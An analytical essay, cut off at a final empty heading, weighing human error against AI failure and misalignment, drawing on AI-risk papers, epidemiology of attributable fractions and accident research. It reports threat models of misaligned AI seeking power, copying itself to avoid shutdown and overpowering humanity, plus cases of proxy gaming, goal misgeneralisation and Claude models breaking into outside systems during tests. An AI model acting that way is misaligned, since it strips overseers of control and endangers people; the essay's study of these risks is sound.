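# Human Error or AI: Comparing Two Sources of Risk from Advanced Technology

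## The claim that people are the greater danger

People can do great harm with advanced technology, and AI systems may become able to do great harm of their own. Writers on AI disagree about which is the greater worry. The dispute sharpened in 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter calling for a pause on AI research and development. The Center for AI Safety, a research group, published a one-sentence statement that listed extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Cerf and Waytz, a neuroscientist who works on nuclear decision-making and a professor of management, responded to both that year with *If you worry about humanity, you should be more scared of humans*, in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. They accept that AI could become an imminent danger, but they see "a far bigger threat to humanity" in human decision-making and think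 AI is currently the best tool for reducing that threat.

Much of Cerf and Waytz's case is a list of harms that people already cause without AI. People spread false news, crash cars, miss diagnoses and let hackers in, and senior leaders in war games have been too ready to launch catastrophic attacks. Cerf and Waytz add that a machine's faults are easier to fix than a person's. Their example is an algorithm that the insurer UnitedHealth used to score patients' health risks. It measured illness by the cost of care, and because society spends less on black patients, it scored them as healthier than they were. The researchers who found the fault were able to modify the algorithm to produce relatively unbiased scores.

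*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) cites, as a warning, what appears to be the same case. It reports that the software selected fewer than half as many black patients for extra care as it should have. It classes this as "proxy gaming", in which a system scores well on a measurable stand-in for the goal but misses the goal itself. Both readings are fair, because the fault was easy to fix once somebody had looked, but until then it affected every patient the software scored.

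Cerf and Waytz also argue that people discussing AI should ask whether it does a task better than a person would, instead of asking, as they tend to, whether it does the task perfectly. This seems right. A hospital that rejects a machine because it errs, and keeps a doctor who errs more, makes its patients worse off. Cerf and Waytz cite research on hiring and lending in which managers did roughly this, rejecting biased algorithms in favour of more biased humans. But the test requires a person who does the same job and a count of errors on both sides, so it can't be applied to a danger that has no human counterpart.

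Their remedy is a partnership in which people make the most serious decisions with AI's help. Cerf is developing one version, a "digital twin" that reproduces a leader's reasoning under calmer and less biased conditions. A person with good judgment and a good AI will not necessarily make better decisions together, because the result depends on whether the person checks the AI's output. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 participants labelled data with AI assistance and were less likely to correct the AI's wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort.

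### Poor judgement and malice

"Human risk" can mean two things. *Human error* is an action or omission by a person or organisation that causes harm nobody intended. *Malice* is the deliberate use of a technology to cause harm. Some authors call the two "error" and "terror". Britain's Health and Safety Executive uses a different distinction, which *Classification of Human Failure in Chemical Plants* applies to accidents in South Korea. It separates unintentional errors from violations, in which someone knowingly does wrong. An operator who skips a safety check to save time commits a violation under that scheme. If the plant then explodes, the explosion still counts as human error in the sense used here, because the operator did not intend it.

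Cerf and Waytz worry mostly about error by leaders who do not want a nuclear war but judge badly under pressure. The philosopher Michael Huemer reaches a similar-sounding conclusion in "I, for One, Welcome Our Robot Overlords", a 2025 paper in *AI & Society*, but he sees the gravest danger in human misuse of AI, which is a worry about malice. The difference matters because the two worries suggest opposite responses. A very capable AI adviser helps a leader who wants to avoid a war, but it also helps one who wants to win a war.

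*Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) develops the misuse argument in detail for artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as AI that surpasses people in virtually every cognitive capacity. If developers succeed in aligning AGI, so that it tries to do what its designers or users want, it will also do what a would-be dictator wants. A small group with a near-monopoly on such a system could take control covertly or manipulate a population into accepting its rule. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung doubt that any human can be trusted with so much power.

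This kind of catastrophe requires a fairly obedient AI, because nobody can carry out a plan with a system that does not follow it. The paper therefore describes a tradeoff, because many current techniques for making AI follow human intentions plausibly raise the risk of catastrophic misuse. It does not treat the tradeoff as inescapable, and it proposes good governance and technical controls on AI systems to ease it. But if the paper is right, the human risk and the AI risk cannot simply be weighed against each other, because work that reduces one may increase the other.

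Earlier versions of the claim tended to blur error and malice. Love (2016), in *Fear Humans, Not Artificial Intelligence*, held that machines would remain a threat only when people directed them "by malice or through carelessness". His main example fits neither word very well. He imagines an AI in charge of the American nuclear arsenal during the Cold War, which infers a Soviet attack after a reactor melts down and the power grid fails. When the President orders it in a shaky voice to stand down, the AI takes the shakiness as a sign of coercion and launches. Love attributes this to human incompetence, but one could as easily attribute it to the AI's own error.

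### The case for a new kind of agent

Describing Love's scenario requires a third term, *AI failure*, which is harm that arises from what an AI system itself does. It comes in two forms. In the first, the system is not good enough at its task. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), written at Google DeepMind, gives the example of an AI agent that runs a power grid, has no information that a transmission line needs maintenance, overloads it and causes a blackout.

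The other form is *misalignment*, in which the system pursues aims that its developers or users did not want. Bengio and colleagues describe a small, harmless case in which researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always sat in the same place in a game. When they moved the coin, the agent could still navigate the game well, but it ignored the coin and went to the old spot.

The best short answer to Cerf and Waytz is that a capable misaligned system would be a new kind of agent, so the record of human mistakes puts no upper limit on what it could do. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung give the usual reasoning. Power and resources are useful for almost any goal, so a system whose goals differ from ours would have a reason to gather them and to stop people from interfering. If it were also capable enough to overpower humanity, it might do so. The result could be an *existential catastrophe*,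 meaning human extinction or a permanent loss of most of humanity's prospects.

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a misaligned AI differs from ordinary accidents because it might resist efforts to contain it. Oil spills and nuclear contamination are hard to clean up, but they do not work against the people cleaning them up. A misaligned AI could, for example, make backup copies of itself in case someone switched it off.

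Shah and colleagues base their approach to safety on this contrast. They argue that standard engineering practices such as testing work well when there is no adversary, and have already made severe harm from human mistakes extremely unlikely. They expect the same to hold for AI mistakes, so they consider severe harm from such mistakes significantly less likely than severe harm from misuse or misalignment. If they are right, this weakens much of Cerf and Waytz's evidence. Even if people make far more everyday errors than machines do, that is little evidence about who will cause a catastrophe, because everyday errors rarely lead to one.

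It is not obvious that good practice has human error under control. Shah and colleagues concede that severe harm is rare partly because they set such a high bar for what counts as severe. Hendrycks and colleagues credit luck more than wisdom for the absence of a nuclear war during the Cold War.

The argument from misalignment also has weak points. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung discuss the objection that extreme power-seeking may not serve a goal much better than moderate power-seeking, and that it has drawbacks. They reply that the drawbacks would be small for a sufficiently superior system, and that an open-ended goal such as "maximise pleasure" always leaves a use for more power. Another objection is that a trained system may have a mix of competing habits and not consistently pursue any single goal. They answer that any system that deserves to be called AGI would be able to plan, and that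 through planning it would recognise that power is useful. They consider the overall argument credible but not established, because they think establishing it would take extensive empirical evidence.

Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, argue that AI depends on people for its electricity, chips and data centres, so it would have no reason to dispense with us until machines ran that entire supply chain. They add that every step towards full automation gives people a chance to notice and intervene. They worry more about misuse and about flawed, not especially intelligent AI in places such as nuclear command. They share Cerf and Waytz's doubts about the focus on extinction without agreeing that the trouble lies mainly in human judgement.

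Bengio and colleagues list three conditions for a severe loss of control: the system must be able to undermine human control, it must have a propensity to do so, and people must deploy it where it has the opportunity. They judged, from evidence published before December 2025, that AI systems lacked the necessary capabilities. That judgement is now a year old, and the field has moved quickly. They also report that experts disagree about whether human extinction is plausible.

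The answer to Cerf and Waytz shows that past human error is a poor guide to how bad a misaligned system could be, but it does not show that such a system is likely.

### How many of AI's dangers run through people

Even someone who worries only about AI has to deal with people, as the most familiar division of AI's dangers makes plain. Hendrycks and colleagues sort catastrophic AI risks by their cause:

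- **Malicious use.** Someone sets out to do harm and AI helps. In 1995 the cult Aum Shinrikyo released poison gas in the Tokyo subway, killing 13 people and seriously injuring 5,800, with the aim of bringing about the end of the world. AI could give such a group skills it would otherwise lack.
- **AI race.** Companies or states, afraid of falling behind, deploy unsafe systems or hand decisions over to them, although this is in no one's interest.
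- **Organisational risks.** A developer has an accident. Researchers at OpenAI once flipped the sign of a reward by mistake while tidying up code, and a system they were training to be helpful produced hateful and sexually explicit text overnight.
- **Rogue AIs.** People lose control of systems that pursue goals against human interests.

Hendrycks and colleagues point out that many high-risk technologies share the first three hazards, and that only the fourth is unique to AI. People cause the first three, through malice, competitive haste or organisational mistakes. One hazard can also lead to another. For example, a company racing its competitors may spend less on information security, and a model may then leak to someone who intends harm.

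"Three out of four" is easy to overinterpret because the number depends on how the risks are categorised. Shah and colleagues also use four categories: misuse, misalignment, mistakes by the AI, and structural risks, which come from the way many people, organisations and AI systems interact. Two of these start with what the AI does. Bengio and colleagues use three categories, and put both unreliable systems and loss of control under "malfunctions". None of the categories is given a probability, and a single one could account for most of the danger.

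The race also fits poorly with the idea of human error, because each company in it may be making a sensible decision given what the others are doing. Shah and colleagues define structural risks as those that changing one person's behaviour, or one system's alignment, would not have prevented. The decision aids that Cerf and Waytz favour seem unlikely to help much here, since a chief executive with perfect judgement might still decide to hurry if rivals were hurrying.

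### Four questions in one claim

"People are more dangerous than AI" can be an answer to at least four questions:

1. Who has caused more harm so far?
2. Who errs more often at the same task?
3. Which is likelier to cause a future catastrophe?
4. Where would the next unit of effort do the most good?

Cerf and Waytz make four kinds of claim without distinguishing them. Their points about false news and security breaches concern harm so far. Their points about driving and medical diagnosis concern how well people and AI perform the same task. The phrase "threat to humanity" refers to catastrophe, and their complaint that AI gets too much attention is about where effort should go.

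An invented example shows how far apart the answers can be. Suppose a country has 100 million cars, each travelling 10,000 miles a year. People drive 99 million of them and have one serious crash per million miles. A single company runs the other million as a driverless fleet, which has one serious crash per five million miles.

People have caused far more of the harm so far, with 990,000 serious crashes a year compared to the fleet's 2,000. Most of that gap comes from exposure, the number of occasions on which an error could happen. If the fleet crashed at the same rate as human drivers, people would still account for 99% of the crashes. Comparing error rates on the same task corrects for exposure, and people still do worse, with a rate five times as high.

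The risk of catastrophe is different because every car in the fleet runs the same software. Suppose that in any given year the company has a one in 1,000 chance of sending out a faulty update that makes one car in ten crash on the same morning. This would be a shared failure, a fault that strikes many systems at once because they are copies or share a part. It would cause 100,000 serious crashes in a few hours, more than thirty times the country's normal total for a whole day. Human drivers make many mistakes, but 100,000 of them do not make the same one in a single morning. Averaged over the years, the faulty update adds only about 100 crashes annually, so the fleet remains nearly five times safer per mile than human drivers, even though it is more likely to cause the country's worst day on the roads.

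Now suppose the government has money for one more safety measure. Extra speed cameras would prevent 50 serious crashes a year. For the same price, the government could make the company try every update on 1% of the fleet first, which would cut the number of crashes from a faulty update from 100,000 to 1,000. If the chance of a faulty update is one in 1,000 a year, the trials would prevent 99 crashes a year on average, so they are the better buy, even though people cause nearly all the crashes and drive worse. If the chance is one in 10,000, the trials would prevent only about ten crashes a year and the cameras are the better buy, yet the crash record so far could be the same in both cases.

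## Whether an AI disaster is always a human error

If a faulty update made thousands of driverless cars crash in one morning, the software would have failed, but people would also have written and approved the update. People design, sell, use and regulate every AI system, so one can trace almost any harm from AI back to something a person did or neglected to do. Some critics conclude that AI disasters are really human failures, and that society should work on those failures and spend little on scenarios in which machines take over.

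### The Argument from Human Frailty

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, reconstruct this reasoning from articles, blog posts and interviews, and call it the Argument from Human Frailty. They do not claim that any one critic holds every step. "Frailty" includes physical limits such as poor stamina, mental limits such as bias and forgetfulness, moral failings such as selfishness and recklessness, and the limitations of organisations and communities. Developers show frailty when they fail to foresee what a system will do, users when they trust it too much or use it for bad ends, and regulators when they put their own interests first. The argument therefore counts malice, as well as error, as a human cause of disaster.

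The steps are roughly these:

1. AI poses an existential risk only if human frailty plays a part.
2. If that is so, people can reduce the risk by reducing the relevant frailties.
3. So people can reduce the risk in this way.
4. There are good reasons to reduce those frailties anyway, whatever one thinks about existential risk.
5. If steps 3 and 4 are true, there is little need to devote significant resources to scenarios of AI takeover.

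The conclusion is that there is little need to devote such resources. The scenarios mostly involve a *superintelligence*, an AI far better than people at nearly everything.

Critics who make this argument think that present and near-future AI is dangerous mainly in combination with people. One of them blames "the natural stupidity of believing the hype". Others expect a slow disaster in which existing problems get worse, or a sudden one in which a rogue political leader misuses the technology. Neither disaster requires a superintelligence. If such disasters are more likely than an AI takeover, then work on human failings addresses the main danger and also addresses takeover. Step 4 is easy to accept, since careful developers and competent regulators are worth having in any case, but steps 1 and 5 have problems.

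Step 5 has the bigger gap. A good reason to do one thing is not a reason to leave another undone, and Swoboda and colleagues point out that anyone who thinks society lacks the resources for both would have to show it. They add that work on frailty may itself require the study of takeover. Step 2 refers to the "relevant" frailties, and somebody has to find out which those are. Suppose a company wants to stop its managers from releasing a dangerous model under commercial pressure, so it gives a safety team the power to veto a release. The team then needs to know how to recognize a dangerous model, which depends partly on how a misaligned system would behave during tests. The objection to step 5 is enough to defeat the conclusion as stated.

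The objection to step 1 is that a disaster might happen without being any one person's fault. Researchers working separately might each do something reasonable but produce results that are dangerous only in combination. AI systems might also do some of the research. On its own, this objection is not very convincing, because the definition of frailty already includes the limitations of communities, and a research community that can't tell when its separate results are dangerous together has a serious limitation. Swoboda and colleagues grant that this reply has merit.

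But this reply makes Step 1 uninformative about AI in particular. If the defender counts every such case as frailty, then every harm from any technology involves frailty when traced back far enough, and Step 1 is true of AI in the same way it is true of bridges.

A trivial claim can still be true, so this doesn't refute step 1. But it stretches "reducing frailty" to include almost everything. Swoboda and colleagues count failing to give a system the right values as a frailty of design. On that reading, research on aligning a superintelligence is work on human frailty, and an argument for working on frailty can hardly show that such research is unnecessary. The defender can return to a narrower meaning, but then the separate researchers are again a possible counterexample. This seems the hardest objection to answer.

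Swoboda and colleagues also argue that if superintelligent AI does pose an existential risk, humanity probably gets only one chance to respond correctly. People usually reduce error by learning from earlier errors, but nobody could learn from a failure that killed everyone. This is a fair warning, but it matters only to someone who already thinks superintelligence might be that dangerous. The Argument from Human Frailty leaves that question open. Weaker systems might also fail first, in ways that people survive and can study. The objection is therefore a reason not to rely on the argument, but it doesn't show that the argument is wrong.

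Finally, human frailty may not be curable. Swoboda and colleagues cite researchers who think people are not physically or mentally able to monitor a very capable AI. They also observe that Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun, two leading AI researchers, assess the risk so differently that at least one of them must be badly wrong. Work on ordinary accidents partly supports this pessimism. The psychologist James Reason (1995), in *Understanding adverse events*, held that organisations can moderate human fallibility but can't eliminate it.

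Still, the promise in step 2 is only a reduction, and people can often reduce the effects of a frailty without curing it. For example, a plug that fits the socket only one way works just as well for forgetful people. How much reduction is enough depends on how dangerous the AI is, which is again missing from the argument. The disagreement between Hinton and LeCun doesn't help much either, because we can tell from it that an expert is wrong, but not which one.

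Swoboda and colleagues accept part of the argument. They agree that people could lower many serious risks from AI by reducing familiar human limitations, and they think wider recognition of this would encourage effective regulation.

### Why shares of blame need not add up to 100%

The argument may appeal to people partly because they think of blame as a fixed quantity. If humans are responsible for all of a disaster, no blame seems to be left for the machine. Epidemiologists know this mistake well, because most diseases have several causes and the public wants to know how much each one contributes.

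*Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology* (Rothman and Greenland, 2005) explains Kenneth Rothman's model of causation, which shows what is wrong with the picture. A *component cause* is something without which a particular event would not have happened when it did, given the other conditions. A *sufficient cause* is a minimal set of component causes that together make the event inevitable. Rothman and Greenland describe a person who breaks a hip in a fall on an icy path. An old head injury has damaged the person's balance, the shoes are wrong for the weather and the path has no handrail. All of these conditions were necessary for the fall, so changing any one of them would have prevented it. Another person might break a hip through an entirely different set of causes.

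The *attributable fraction* of a cause is the share of harm that would disappear if one removed that cause and all else stayed the same. *What Does the Population Attributable Fraction Mean?* (Levine, 2006) calculates it by subtracting the risk among people without the exposure from the risk in the whole population, then dividing the result by the risk in the whole population.

In a hypothetical set of 100 accidents involving a machine with a human operator, 60 required both a slip by the operator and a fault in the software. Another 30 required only the slip, and 10 required only the fault.

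| What the accident needed | Accidents | Prevented by removing slips | Prevented by removing faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slip and fault together | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Slip only | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| Fault only | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Total | 100 | 90 | 70 |

The attributable fraction is 90% for slips and 70% for faults. These add up to 160% because removing either cause would have prevented the 60 accidents that needed both, so those accidents count toward both figures. Removing both causes would prevent 100 accidents.

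The same is true of disease figures. Rothman and Greenland give hypothetical yearly rates of head and neck cancer, per 100,000 people, of 1 for those who neither smoke nor drink, 3 for those who only drink, 4 for those who only smoke and 12 for those who do both. If the people in the last group had not smoked, their rate would have been 3, so smoking accounts for 9 of every 12 cases, or 75%. If they had not drunk, it would have been 4, so alcohol accounts for 8 of every 12, or 67%. These shares add up to 142%, and the total has no upper limit as more causes are included.

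People who overlook this draw false conclusions by subtraction. In the 1970s, scientists at the US National Institutes of Health proposed that exposures at work caused as much as 40% of cancer. Some critics replied that smoking, diet, alcohol and other causes already accounted for so much cancer that far less than 40% was left. Rothman and Greenland call this reply fallacious, because exposure at work and smoking can both contribute to the same case. The 40% estimate may have been too high, but the critics' argument didn't show that. Krieger (2017), in *Health Equity and the Fallacy of Treating Causes of Population Health*, finds the same error in much more recent work, although clear refutations go back 80 years. Similarly, even if the common claim that human error causes 94% of car crashes were right, vehicles and roads could still contribute to more than 6%.

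Making the shares add up to 100% requires a rule for dividing accidents that have more than one cause. Our World in Data's *Why isn't it possible to sum up the deaths* mentions methods that take the causes in order. In the invented accidents, taking slips first attributes 90% to people and the remaining 10% to the software, while taking faults first attributes 70% to the software and 30% to people. A writer who wanted to blame either people or machines could therefore quote a true figure from the same accidents.

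*Disease Attribution to Multiple Exposures Using Aggregate Data* proposes instead giving each combination of causes its own share. This would assign 60% to slips and faults together, 30% to slips alone and 10% to faults alone. This is probably the most informative of the three summaries, but it doesn't show whether people or machines are the greater danger, because the largest share is for both together.

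Which cause people notice also depends on what varies around them. Rothman and Greenland use the example of yellow shanks, a trait that appears in certain strains of fowl when they eat yellow corn. A farmer who feeds several strains the same yellow corn sees the trait in only one strain and calls it genetic. Another farmer, who has only the susceptible strain and feeds some of the birds white corn instead, blames the diet. Every case requires both the genes and the diet. Similarly, a hospital whose doctors all use one AI system will tend to see more accidents among the less careful doctors, while a regulator comparing several AI systems used by similar doctors will tend to see more accidents with the worse systems.

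Rothman and Greenland recall a 1960 claim that environmental factors cause as much as 90% of cancer. They reply that if "environment" means everything that isn't genetic, the true figure is 100% for any disease, and one can know this without doing any research. They say the same of genes. The "human frailty" in the Argument from Human Frailty, taken broadly enough, is a category like "environment". It may well have an attributable fraction of 100% for AI takeover, since people would have to build the system. But misalignment would also have an attributable fraction of 100%, since a system with the same goals as its developers would not take over against their wishes. Some incidents already combine human frailty and misalignment. In 2026, Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests that, by Anthropic's account, a misconfiguration had connected to the internet.

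### "Human error" as a verdict

The table depends on correctly deciding which accidents involved a slip. This is difficult in practice, and many safety researchers distrust such decisions. In *Behind Human Error*, Woods, Johannesen and colleagues (1994) report surveys that attributed 70–75% of incidents in anaesthesia to the human element and over 70% of incidents in aviation to the crew. They regard the label "human error" as "a judgment made in hindsight" and think it names a symptom when investigators should look for causes.

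In an early example from the Second World War, pilots confused the flap handle with the landing gear handle because the two looked and felt alike and were in the same place. Dekker recounts in *Disinheriting Fitts and Jones '47* that Paul Fitts and his colleague Jones treated pilot error as the starting point of their study and found that features of the cockpit led pilots into particular mistakes. Dekker has also written that people use "human error" to mean a cause, an effect or a judgement, which makes statistics about it hard to interpret.

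The best-known account of how such accidents happen is in Reason (2000), in *Human error*. Hazardous technologies have many layers of defence, such as alarms, automatic shutdowns, trained operators and written procedures. Every layer has holes, like a slice of Swiss cheese, except that these holes keep opening, closing and moving. An accident usually happens only when the holes in many layers line up for a moment. Two kinds of thing make the holes:

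- **Active failures** are unsafe acts by people in direct contact with the system, such as a nurse or a pilot. They tend to have immediate and short-lived effects.
- **Latent conditions** come from earlier decisions by designers, builders, managers and the people who write procedures. An untrustworthy alarm or a shortage of staff may lie dormant for years before it contributes to an accident.

At Chernobyl, operators set off the explosion through active failures, breaking the plant's rules and switching off one safety system after another. Reason argues that virtually all such acts have a history that leads back through the organisation, and that the Soviet Union's complete lack of a culture of reporting mishaps contributed crucially to the disaster. Latent conditions like this are easier to identify before an accident than active failures are. A manager can find out in advance that operators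 are tired, even when it is hard to foresee exactly what slip they will make.

The crash of an Airbus A320 near Strasbourg shows how what looks like a simple crew mistake can look different in light of similar incidents. According to the accident reports that Woods and colleagues discuss, the crew apparently entered 33 to descend at an angle of 3.3 degrees, but the automation was in a different mode and interpreted the number as 3,300 feet per minute. British Airways pilots had already confused the same two modes in an earlier incident, and another operator had two similar incidents on record. When several crews make the same mistake with the same display, the display is likely part of the explanation.

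Woods and colleagues give several reasons why operators so often get the blame for accidents. An operator is nearly always present when things go wrong. Tracing the causes further back is hard because it means reconstructing what the operator saw and thought at the time. Operators also prevent so many failures that outsiders come to see the system itself as safe, so a rare accident looks like the operator's doing. This complicates any comparison of people with machines, because accident records count the failures people cause and mostly omit the ones they prevent.

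The fourth reason is hindsight. In a typical experiment, researchers give two groups the same description of what somebody did, but tell one group that it ended badly. In a 1991 study by Caplan, Posner and Cheney, anaesthetists rated the same care as substandard if the patient had come to harm and as acceptable if not. In 1975, Baruch Fischhoff told participants how a historical episode had ended and asked them to ignore this when estimating how likely each possible ending had been. They still gave the real ending a higher probability than people who had not been told it. Warning people about the bias does little good, although having them list reasons for and against each possible outcome helps somewhat.

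Woods and colleagues describe a 1991 incident in which an airliner's cockpit displayed 54 warning messages, many contradictory. None indicated that the aircraft was on fire. The crew suspected an engine that was working normally and learned of the fire only when air traffic control told them after landing. They got everyone out safely, and the incident report praised their airmanship. If the aircraft had crashed, an investigator could easily have called their wrong diagnosis the human error that caused the crash.

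None of this means that people are never at fault. Woods and colleagues accept that some actions are clearly erroneous, but they warn against replacing "operator error" with "designer error", because designers also work with limited knowledge, deadlines and budgets. The same warning applies to calling an AI disaster its developers' error. That may be true, but investigators would still have to ask what the developers could have known and why their checks failed.

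There is also a good case for considering individual fault when planning training, because different errors need different remedies. Reason's 1995 paper separates slips, in which someone fails to carry out a sound plan, from mistakes, in which the plan is wrong. It separates both from violations, which Reason treats as a problem of motivation. More practice might prevent mistakes but would probably do little to prevent violations.

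Individual fault matters for accountability too. Reason cites a finding that about 90% of quality lapses in aircraft maintenance were blameless, but the rest were not. He wants organisations to have a "just culture", in which everyone understands the line between blameless and blameworthy acts. If staff fear punishment for every slip, they will hide their slips, and the organisation will lose information it needs. But if nobody answers for recklessness, careful staff have little reason to trust the system. The two approaches are compatible, and Reason's own list of things to improve starts with the person, then moves to the team, the task, the workplace and the institution.

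### The moral crumple zone

When a machine does most of the work, the nearest person may take the blame for events they barely controlled. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, names this after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a collision to protect the driver. In a *moral crumple zone*, the human operator absorbs the moral and legal blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

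Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed 228 people, is one of Elish's main examples. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, and the autopilot disconnected, leaving the pilots to fly without the usual automatic protection against a stall. One of them pulled the nose up, although recovering from a stall requires lowering it. At the most extreme angle, the computer treated its readings as invalid and the stall warning stopped. Whenever a pilot lowered the nose, the readings became valid and the warning started again. The pilots also couldn't feel each other's inputs through the controls.

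French investigators named the system's feedback, the crew's training and the crew's responses among the causes. American news reports focused on the pilots, and some mentioned only further down that Airbus knew about the icing and had begun to replace the sensors, though not yet on this aircraft. Elish also cites research that pilots' skills decline when automation does most of the flying. The pilots did make an error, but the automation had helped to cause it.

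The second example involves AI directly. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a woman who was walking her bicycle across a road in Arizona. Video showed the safety driver behind the wheel glancing down before the impact. The local police chief said that Uber would likely not be at fault and did not rule out charges against the driver. Two months later, the preliminary official report found that the software had failed to recognise the pedestrian correctly. The car's built-in safety features, which probably would have stopped it in time, did not work while Uber's software was driving. In Rothman's terms, the driver's inattention was probably one of several component causes, but for a while the public discussion treated it as the only one.

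The person nearest the machine does not always take the blame. In the 1980s a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave massive overdoses in six known accidents. It signaled to technicians that it had not delivered a dose when it had, so they gave another. The lawsuits were against the manufacturer, and a newspaper blamed the computer in a headline. Elish suggests that the technicians escaped blame partly because they had no way of knowing about the fault, and partly because the accidents became public almost two years after the first overdose, when investigators had already found the manufacturer responsible. Her cases show that misplaced blame happens and suggest when to expect it, but they are too few and too deliberately chosen to show how common it is.

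Elish thinks it is reasonable to hold people accountable, since society cannot hold a machine accountable in the same way. She objects that "human error" usually means the operator's error and leaves out the people who designed the system. Correcting this moves blame from one group of people to another, which a defender of the Argument from Human Frailty could welcome. But it is harder to blame the designers when an AI learns its behaviour. Nobody programmed the game-playing agent to ignore the coin and run to where the coin used to be. Its developers are a cause of what it did, because they trained it, but there is no faulty line of code to blame one of them for.

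### What a usable attribution needs

Someone who says that human error caused an accident is comparing what happened with something that did not happen. Woods and colleagues illustrate this with fire. Nobody names oxygen as the cause of an ordinary house fire, because oxygen is always there. But oxygen is the obvious cause of a fire in a laboratory that was supposed to keep it out. The chemistry is the same in both fires, but people name different causes because they compare each fire with a different alternative.

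Attributing a disaster to human error requires a stated alternative, and "without human error" is too vague to be one. Levine makes this point about obesity. The number of deaths a country would avoid by eliminating obesity depends on how it did so, because better diets and more exercise would affect health differently from widespread liposuction. She therefore thinks an attributable fraction means little as a measure of preventable harm unless somebody names an intervention that could achieve the reduction.

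In the 100 accidents, slips have the larger attributable fraction, at 90%, but no known training removes all slips. If the best available training stops one slip in three, it prevents 30 accidents, whereas a software repair that removes nine faults in ten prevents 63. Replacing the operators with more software would remove their slips completely, but it would also remove the people who had been catching some of the software's faults. "All else" would then not stay the same, so the 90% figure would not predict the result.

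An attribution also needs a stated purpose, because blame, prediction and prevention call for different comparisons. To decide whether an operator deserves blame, one should compare the operator with similar people who have the same information and do not know the outcome. Woods and colleagues recommend a version of this, in which experienced practitioners judge what they would have done at each point. AI developers should be judged in a similar way. A company that skipped the tests competent developers would have run before releasing a model deserves more blame than one that ran them, even if their models do the same harm.

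Prediction requires knowing whether the mix of causes will stay the same. Rothman and Greenland stress that the strength of any cause depends on how common the causes it acts with are. Suppose engineers halve the number of software faults in the example and the operators do not change. The accidents that needed both causes fall from 60 to 30, those that needed only a fault fall from ten to five, and the 30 that needed only a slip remain. Slips now account for 60 of 65 accidents, or 92%, up from 90%, although the operators are no worse than before. If the software got worse, their share would fall.

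"An AI disaster is always a human error" is of little use for prediction even if it is true, because people also build the AI systems that never cause a disaster, so human involvement doesn't show which systems are dangerous. To help with prevention, the claim must specify what somebody could do differently. For example, people can check the claim "The company would have found the problem if it had let outside testers examine the model for another month" against what such testers have found before, and decide whether the extra month of testing is worth the delay.

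## What theory and records of past accidents show

Writers on both sides of the dispute cite past accidents as evidence, and many rely on a distinction from the astronomer Martin Rees's book *Our Final Hour*. Rees argued that new technology would let small groups, or even one person, cause a catastrophe through "terror", meaning malice, or through "error". *Error and Terror*, an article from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, adds that a mistake could kill as many people as an attack.

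Torres (2016), in *Agential Risks*, argued that far more people could destroy humanity by accident than would do it on purpose. Anyone who meant to do it would have to want everyone else dead and be willing to die too. Most states and political terrorists don't want this, because they want to rule or change the world, which requires people to survive. Torres found no notable group that had set out to kill everyone, including itself. The cult Aum Shinrikyo wanted an apocalypse but expected its own members to survive, and members of Heaven's Gate killed only themselves. An accident requires no such motive, and even would-be attackers can cause one. For example, a cult preparing a limited attack might let something worse escape, so the IEET article counts would-be attackers among the people who might err.

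The risk a group poses depends on both its size and how likely each member is to cause a disaster, so a larger group is not always more dangerous. Suppose 500 people could each destroy the world, and each has a 1% chance per decade of doing so by mistake. That makes five expected accidents per decade, while one determined attacker among them adds one expected attack. If better training cut the error rate to 0.01%, the expected number of accidents would fall to 0.05, one-twentieth of the expected attacks.

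### Five hundred buttons

The example of 500 people comes from Torres's *Who would destroy the world?* (2016), an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. Each person has a "doomsday button" and a 1% chance per decade of pressing it by accident. If the mistakes are independent, the chance that nobody presses a button in a decade is 0.99^500, or about 0.7%, so the chance of disaster is about 99.3%. The IEET article also has a version with 10 billion people, each with one chance in 100 million of pressing the button. On average they would press it 100 times, so humanity would almost certainly not survive.

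The arithmetic is right, but small changes to the assumptions make a big difference to the answer.

| Assumptions | Chance of disaster per decade |
|---|---|
| 500 people, 1% each, independent mistakes | 99.3% |
| As above, but one decade in ten is "bad": everyone's chance is 10% then and zero otherwise | 10% |
| 500 people, and each press also needs an independent mistake by a second person (1%) | 4.9% |
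| As above, but the second person errs half the time once the first has | 92% |
| Ten people, 1% each, independent mistakes | 9.6% |

A bad decade might come from a shared cause, such as a confusing redesign of the button. Each person's average risk is still 1% per decade, but the mistakes now cluster in the bad decades. This lowers the chance that anyone presses the button, and further presses after the first do no extra harm. A shared failure in the driverless fleet, by contrast, was dangerous because every extra crash did extra harm.

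Requiring two mistakes greatly reduces the risk if the mistakes are independent, but most of that protection disappears if the second person tends to trust the first or both are reading the same faulty screen. Even the 4.9% risk is for only one decade, and over a century it rises to about 39%.

The number of people with access to a dangerous technology matters as much as how careful they are. With independent mistakes and no safeguards, it takes 69 people for the chance of disaster to reach 50% in a decade. Torres's conclusion depends on dangerous technologies becoming widely accessible, and there is some reason to doubt that many people will soon have anything like the button. In *Existential Terrorism*, Kallenborn and Ackerman (2023) judged it extremely unlikely that terrorists could destroy humanity, at least in the near to medium term. Among existing weapons, they think only engineered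 pathogens could plausibly let a small group threaten humanity directly, and both nature and public health responses would hinder this. They write about attackers, but the same obstacles apply to accidents, and somebody who isn't trying to end the world would have to get past them by chance. Kallenborn and Ackerman add that biotechnology is getting easier to use and that experts disagree about how much this changes, so more people could gain the ability to cause such a disaster.

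### Whether more intelligent agents make fewer mistakes

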